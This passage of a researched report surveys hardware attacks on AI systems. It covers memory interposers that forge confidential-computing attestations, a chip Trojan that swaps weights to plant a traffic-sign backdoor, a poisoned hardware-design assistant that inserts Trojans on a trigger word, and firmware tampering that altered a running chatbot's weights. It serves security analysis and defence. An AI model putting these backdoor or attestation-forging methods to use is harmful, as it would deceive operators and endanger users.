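| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

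A discarded write is dangerous because these systems don't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't detect that a value it reads is out of date. Suppose an address holds an encrypted 3 and the program replaces it with 8. If that write is discarded, the processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly to 3.

On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues applied this to page tables, the same structures that Rowhammer attacks corrupt on graphics cards. When Intel's trusted firmware sets up a new page table, it first fills the memory with empty entries. The interposer discards those writes, so entries that the attacker prepared stay in place. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in memory.

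In one test, researchers switched on a victim's debug mode. The victim's memory uses a different key, so their change decrypted to random bits, and each attempt had a 50% chance of turning the setting on. Five attempts would give about a 97% chance of at least one success. They then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original data, so the victim's attestation still looked normal.

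In the other test, the researchers started a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced the stored hash of its software with the hash of a trusted virtual machine's software. The processor then signed a false attestation with its genuine key. DDRop reports no test with a GPU, but a rogue virtual machine that passes this check could presumably use a real protected GPU and still leak everything the customer sends.

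DDRop is also easier to hide than TEE.fail. It runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker can do everything in software.

### What integrity and freshness cost

TDX has an optional mode that stores a cryptographic checksum, called a message authentication code (MAC), with each block of memory. Intel (2025) recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM and offers it on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors. The mode would have stopped DDRop from switching on the victim's debug mode, but not from forging the attacker's own attestation.

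Freshness requires the processor to track which version of each block is the latest. Intel's earlier SGX, for ordinary PCs, had this protection. The usual design gives each block a counter that rises with every write and includes the counter in the block's checksum. The counters don't fit inside the processor, so a second layer of counters protects them, and so on up to a single counter that stays on the chip.

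If memory is divided into 64-byte blocks and eight counters fill one block, the counters take up about a seventh as much space as the data. Protecting 512 megabytes takes eight layers of counters, and protecting a terabyte takes 12. In the worst case, the processor has to check every layer for each read. Caching reduces the delay, but the delay is still a serious problem for a server.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection when it moved SGX to servers and raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. They say that combining such large memories with the older guarantees needs more research. Intel has told them that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, can't fix the encryption in existing chips.

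Another approach is to have the memory module check the traffic too. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes modules with their own secret keys. The processor and the module attach encrypted checksums to their messages and keep a shared counter, so a missing write should make their counts differ. This avoids the layers of counters, but it makes writes slower than reads and requires new memory modules, whose manufacturers the customer would also have to trust.

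### The dispute over physical access

Intel says TEE.fail doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. It also points out that it described the limits of this encryption in 2021, and it didn't plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

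Chuang and colleagues accept that the makers documented this limit, but argue that many products ignore it. Server processors rely on the data centre for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid having to trust whoever runs the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location, so the person with the most to gain from an attack may have the server at home.

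De Meulemeester and colleagues argue more broadly that chipmakers and cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. They add that an attacker could install an interposer during delivery, or a government could order the operator to give it access.

The importance of this gap depends on where the machine is. The engineer at Ritual notes that large cloud companies have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and that installing an interposer there would leave traces and involve several people. Their customers still get useful protection against hacked software and ordinary staff, but a customer who rents a GPU from an unknown host gets much less, since the attestation looks the same either way.

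The researchers carried out their attacks on their own machines, test networks and non-production systems. No criminal cases are known, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a forged attestation passes the checks meant to detect it.

Some attacks don't need physical access, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover them. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on SEV-SNP that redirects the traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. As a result, critical memory protections never start properly, and a malicious hypervisor can read a customer's memory or forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from its older EPYC Milan processors, partly through a flaw in the controller for the chip's fuses.

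### Proving where a machine is

If encryption can't keep out someone with physical possession of a server, customers need to know who has it. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in one. Several blockchain services are adopting these measures.

According to the engineer at Ritual, Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, but Google's attestation for TDX contained no such signature. The same Google firmware on a server in someone's basement would therefore produce matching evidence, though Google was reportedly working on a fix. Amazon's Nitro also identifies the operator, but it doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel and AMD do, so the customer has to trust Amazon completely.

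Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any operator sign for the processors it controls. When the engineer wrote in 2026, Intel had not released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A separate alliance sends people to check that machines are where their operators say they are, which is slow because they have to verify every processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes an automatic check that links the processor's attestation to a second one from a security component called a TPM.

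Proof that a protected machine exists in a good data centre doesn't prove that the customer is talking to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine while the customer checked a legitimate one. As with the borrowed GPU attestation, the evidence is genuine but comes from the wrong machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

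In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its forthcoming Diamond Rapids processors and focus on TDX, while supporting existing SGX systems into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX, so switching from SGX won't by itself protect customers from an interposer.

Intel (2026) also promotes TDX Connect, which extends a protected virtual machine to devices such as GPUs, as "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads". This should make the link to the GPU safer and faster. But the customer would still rely on the processor's attestation to know that the link is protected, and someone with an interposer may be able to forge that attestation.

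## Tampering and Trojans in the hardware supply chain

Attestation can show that a processor is genuine, but not that its design was free of tampering when the factory made it. An accelerator passes through many companies between the first design files and a data centre or second-hand shop, and a dishonest employee or supplier could change something at almost every step.

Researchers have built hidden circuits that sabotage neural networks, and US prosecutors have documented large-scale smuggling of AI chips. But nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit in a commercial AI chip, and the best-known reports of secret implants and backdoors remain unproven.

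| Step | What someone could change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuit description, or a ready-made block from another company | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Fabrication | The layout the factory works from | Inferred from laboratory work |
| Packaging | One of several chips that share a package | Research papers only |
| Board assembly | An extra component on the circuit board | Laboratory demonstration and a disputed allegation |
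| Firmware | The software in a server's management chips | Laboratory demonstration and documented flaws |
| Shipping | The destination, or the equipment in the box | Documented cases |
| Resale | The label, the chip under it or the amount of memory | Documented cases |

### A Trojan that replaces weights

A hardware Trojan is a hidden circuit that makes a chip misbehave under conditions the attacker chose. In an AI accelerator, it could create a backdoor without changing the model file. But the attacker usually doesn't know which networks customers will run on the chip, and often those networks don't exist yet.

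Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, got around this with a Trojan that stays inactive until the attacker programs it. The attacker therefore needs access twice. They first add the circuit during design or manufacture, perhaps as the supplier of a ready-made block. Once the product is in use, they copy the network from a device, work out which weights to change and load the replacements into the Trojan. With a car, they could do this in a workshop or through a remote update. Every car of a model could carry the dormant circuit, and the attacker could activate it in only a few.

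The accelerator can't hold a whole network, so it fetches the weights from main memory in blocks. The Trojan is in the circuit that receives them. It compares the address of each block with a stored list, and if they match, a pattern of bits determines which lines of the block it replaces. In a block of four lines, for example, the pattern 0010 would replace only the third. (Real blocks have up to 64 lines of 16 bytes each.)

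The accelerator then calculates with the replacement weights. The copy in main memory never changes, so its checksum and signature remain valid, and a backdoor detector that examines the model file finds nothing wrong.

### Keeping the list of changes short

The Trojan has little memory, so the researchers looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. They wanted a network to read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever the picture contained a trigger pattern T. In mathematical terms, they looked for changes δ to the weights θ that minimise

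‖δ‖₀, the number of weights that change,

while meeting two conditions for every picture x of a stop sign:

f(x; θ + δ) = stop

f(x + T; θ + δ) = right of way

They changed only the network's last layer. They needed none of the original training data, just 30 photographs of stop signs they took in their own city.

Quantization made the problem harder. Directly penalising the number of changes produced backdoors with as few as two changed weights, but those two changes were so large that they altered the layer's scale. This changed the stored integer for almost every other weight, so the Trojan would have had to hold nearly the whole layer. Penalising the total size of the changes worked better because the scale stayed the same.

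The table shows how many weights had to change for the trigger to work 90% of the time, as measured before quantization.

| Trigger's share of the picture | Penalty on number of changes: before quantization | Same, after quantization | Penalty on size of changes: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 4% | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

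A larger trigger needs fewer changes, but people are more likely to notice it on a real sign.

### What the Trojan achieved

Warnecke and colleagues added the Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. The target was an 8-bit VGG16 network that recognises German traffic signs. With 30 replaced weights and the largest trigger, the attack worked 78% of the time. Replacing more weights raised this to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean 8-bit network. The Trojan made the circuit only 0.24% larger, roughly 300 of the FPGA's basic elements, and didn't slow the accelerator.

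The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage matches only the last layer, which has about 44,000. VGG16 has more than 14 million weights, so the true share is hundreds of times smaller. However, the paper's description of the attack as reliable is generous, since the trigger fails about one time in five. A car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, and a few correct readings might be enough to make it stop.

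The researchers also skipped a difficult step, because they could load the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. An ordinary chip has fixed circuits, so an attacker would have to build in a hidden way to program the Trojan, which would take up space and give an inspector more to find. The researchers argue that the attack would carry over easily to chips such as Google's TPU because the architecture is similar, but they haven't built such a chip.

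A developer can block this Trojan without finding it by changing the order in which the accelerator receives the weights. The Trojan's stored list then points to the wrong weights.

Another option is to run the same quantized network in software and compare its raw scores with the hardware's. Raw scores should reveal more than final answers, because integer arithmetic should produce identical scores on both, and a few replaced weights may shift a score without changing the answer. The tester would have to repeat the comparison throughout the product's life, since a Trojan that nobody has programmed yet won't affect the scores.

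### Sabotage in the design files

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware language such as Verilog, and software turns this code into a circuit. Hiding a Trojan in the code used to take considerable skill. In the paper *Lowering the Bar*, Jason Blocklove, Ramesh Karri and Hammond Pearce studied how language models change that. According to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Caution*, they found that tools such as ChatGPT can create Trojans that leak data or give an attacker remote access. Blocklove says AI tools "definitely simplify the process of adding these vulnerabilities", and Karri points out that nobody can patch a hardware flaw after manufacture.

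The same summary goes too far in calling these Trojans undetectable. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, a 2026 review by Knechtel, Sinanoglu, Karri and colleagues, describes an AI detector called TrojanLoC that scored 99% on a measure combining missed Trojans and false alarms. The review also covers TrojanGYM, which keeps rewriting a Trojan until it gets past a detector. It succeeded 83% of the time, but against detectors of another type. Neither figure measures how well TrojanLoC would do against an attacker who had practised on it.

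Even a very accurate Trojan detector leaves engineers with false alarms to check. Suppose it catches 99% of Trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean modules. In a design with 1,000 modules, one of which contains a Trojan, it will probably flag that one and about ten clean ones. An engineer then has to work out which of the eleven is malicious.

An honest engineer could also add a Trojan without knowing it. In the RTL-Breaker attack, someone poisons the public code used to train a design assistant. The assistant then writes normal circuits unless a request contains a certain rare word, in which case it adds a Trojan that passes the usual functional checks. One defence cut the attack's success rate to 33%. Another brought it close to zero by reducing each request to its functional requirements and checking whether the assistant's answer changes, but this works only if the trigger word isn't part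 of those requirements.

Accidental flaws may give an attacker an easier way in. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to test the part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, that receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. In a simulation, it accepted all 31 commands they sent, and they saw 30 of them reach other parts of the accelerator without any check on who had sent them. This isn't necessarily a vulnerability in a finished product, because the surrounding chip may block untrusted commands first. But a careful saboteur might leave out such a check deliberately, because the omission would look like an oversight.

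### Several suppliers in one package

Many new processors consist of several smaller chips, called chiplets, mounted side by side on a silicon base that connects them. Different companies can supply the chiplets, which may all share memory. Knechtel and colleagues warn that a malicious chiplet could read other chiplets' traffic or send messages that appear to come from them.

Chiplets also exchange messages to keep their copies of shared data consistent. These messages are invisible to the operating system, so a Trojan that forges them could alter memory that page tables are supposed to protect. An attacker might also use a chiplet to infer a network's structure from the timing of memory traffic, because language models move their weights in very regular patterns. These attacks come from research on general-purpose processors, and Knechtel and colleagues say nobody has properly studied them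 on AI systems built from chiplets.

One proposed defence is to put the security checks in the silicon base, which every message between chiplets has to cross. The base doesn't need the newest technology, so an older, trusted factory could make it. The checks would slow the system by about 4% on average.

### What inspection can find

To inspect a finished chip, a laboratory removes the package, strips the chip layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software traces the wires in the pictures and produces a netlist, a list of every logic gate and its connections. The inspector can compare this netlist with the one the designer sent to the factory.

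The two lists will differ if the factory added something, but a Trojan added by the designer or a supplier appears in both. Warnecke and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to finding their own circuit, since the inspector has no clean version to compare against and must recognise a small malicious function in a large, unfamiliar design. They consider this infeasible in practice, although a state could afford to do it for a few chips.

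Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a Trojan. If the Trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Measuring the chip's power use may not help, because an idle circuit that adds 0.24% to the chip could easily draw less power than the normal variation between chips.

Inspection also destroys the chip. If the Trojan is in the design, one sample is enough because every chip contains it. If someone swapped a few units later, an inspector may have to destroy many chips to find one. For example, if 1% of a shipment is altered, destroying 20 chips gives only an 18% chance of including an altered one, and a 95% chance requires destroying 299.

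Companies can try to prevent tampering by keeping their design files secret and vetting everyone who handles them, or by publishing the design so outsiders can check it. Neither measure stops a factory from making a circuit that differs from the design. Warnecke and colleagues therefore conclude that critical uses need a trusted factory, and they note that Europe and the United States have subsidised domestic chipmaking partly for this reason.

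### The disputed implants in Supermicro boards

An attacker can add a component to the circuit board instead of altering the chip. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

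Such an implant is technically feasible. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a tiny chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to take control of the device. This demonstration isn't evidence that anyone put an implant in a Supermicro server. The Supermicro allegation also concerned general-purpose servers, not AI accelerators.

### Changing weights after the model has loaded

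Altered firmware can give an attacker similar control without extra hardware. A modern server has several small computers besides its main processor. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely, and a data processing unit (DPU) handles network traffic and can often read and write the server's memory directly. Anyone who alters their firmware at the factory, in transit or through a later break-in may be able to control the server from below the operating system.

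On 29 October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration, shared exclusively with CNN, of such an attack on a running language model (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Eclypsium remotely changed the model's weights on an Nvidia platform, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the attack took less than a minute and that users noticed nothing.

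Operators usually verify a model when they load it. After that, the weights are ordinary data in memory, and a component with enough privileges can change them. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this "an integrity gap" between the verified file and the model that answers questions. The Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues exploits the same gap from inside the chip. Checking the weights again while the model runs could expose the change Eclypsium describes, unless the attacker has also altered the checking software, but it wouldn't expose the change the Trojan makes.

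Tampering could affect the code a model writes as well as its political or medical answers. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the report's warning that an altered model could be biased towards writing insecure code. A company that uses the model for programming might then build the attacker's preferred weakness into its own products.

According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must already control the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections must be off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how many real servers are exposed. The Rowhammer research showed that BIOS settings often leave one such protection, the IOMMU, off.

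An attacker could also plausibly get into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). NVIDIA reports that its security team, working without the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package common in data-centre servers. They ranged from badly handled passwords to memory errors.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers. It also announced in December 2025 that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025), and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents the demonstration as a partnership with Nvidia. However, two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. The firm also briefed the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

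The demonstration is convincing evidence that someone with this much control can covertly steer a model's answers. It is weaker evidence of a new way to attack a system, because an attacker who can rewrite a server's memory could often read users' questions or change the answers directly. However, altered weights may be harder to notice than altered text.

### Counterfeits, smuggling and trackers

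Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by journalists in 2014 describe how the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed implants and sent it on. This is the clearest documented precedent for tampering with AI servers during delivery, though it involved networking hardware.

Fraud is much better documented than espionage at the resale stage. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips in distribution channels among the risks for companies that run AI. In 2024 and 2025, repair technicians reported second-hand RTX 4090 cards that contained older, cheaper GPUs with false markings. Workshops in China have also rebuilt genuine RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory instead of 24 GB, to run larger models. These cards work as advertised, but their buyers depend on modified firmware from an unknown source. The same is true of unlocked mining cards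 sold second-hand.

A buyer can usually detect a fake card by measuring its speed and memory. A genuine card with malicious firmware could pass both tests, so the buyer should also check the firmware's signature or reinstall the firmware from the manufacturer.

Smugglers mostly want the hardware to work normally, and they alter only its paperwork or labels. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. In the same investigation, prosecutors said workers in US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

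Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 in another smuggling investigation (James, 2026, *Nvidia employee detained in Taiwan as part of chip smuggling probe*). The suspected offence was falsifying business documents, because no Taiwanese law makes it a crime to export AI chips to China. Nvidia called smuggling "a nonstarter". The case remains an allegation.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. A tracker doesn't affect the chip's calculations, but it shows that someone can open a delivery, add a device and close it again without the customer's knowledge.

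### The H20 dispute and proof of location

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding them would help hackers.

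A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who doubted that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor. The reader adds that racks and buildings shield the chips from radio signals, and that operators can easily block shutdown commands sent over a cable. This is a good argument against a satellite receiver in the chip, but it's less convincing against commands hidden in ordinary driver updates, which operators install themselves. Inspection can't easily settle the matter, because proving that a GPU contains no Trojan is as hard as finding one.

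The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, was the proposal that worried China. It would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and required exporters to report diverted chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install.

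Location verification doesn't need a satellite receiver. As in attestation, the chip signs a random number with a secret key, but the trusted server that sent the number also measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is

d = 200 km/ms × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it's no more than 200 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, an answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer, which makes a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

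The key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracts it can use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. The smuggler can also disconnect the GPU, so the rules would have to treat a missing response as a warning sign, even though some legitimate customers keep their machines offline for security.

Verifying a chip's location doesn't require the ability to shut the chip down. A rule that made chips stop working outside approved countries would be far more intrusive, and it would let anyone who stole the shutdown key disable data centres. It would also depend on locks inside hardware that the smuggler owns, like the fuse settings Kate bypassed on Nvidia's mining card.
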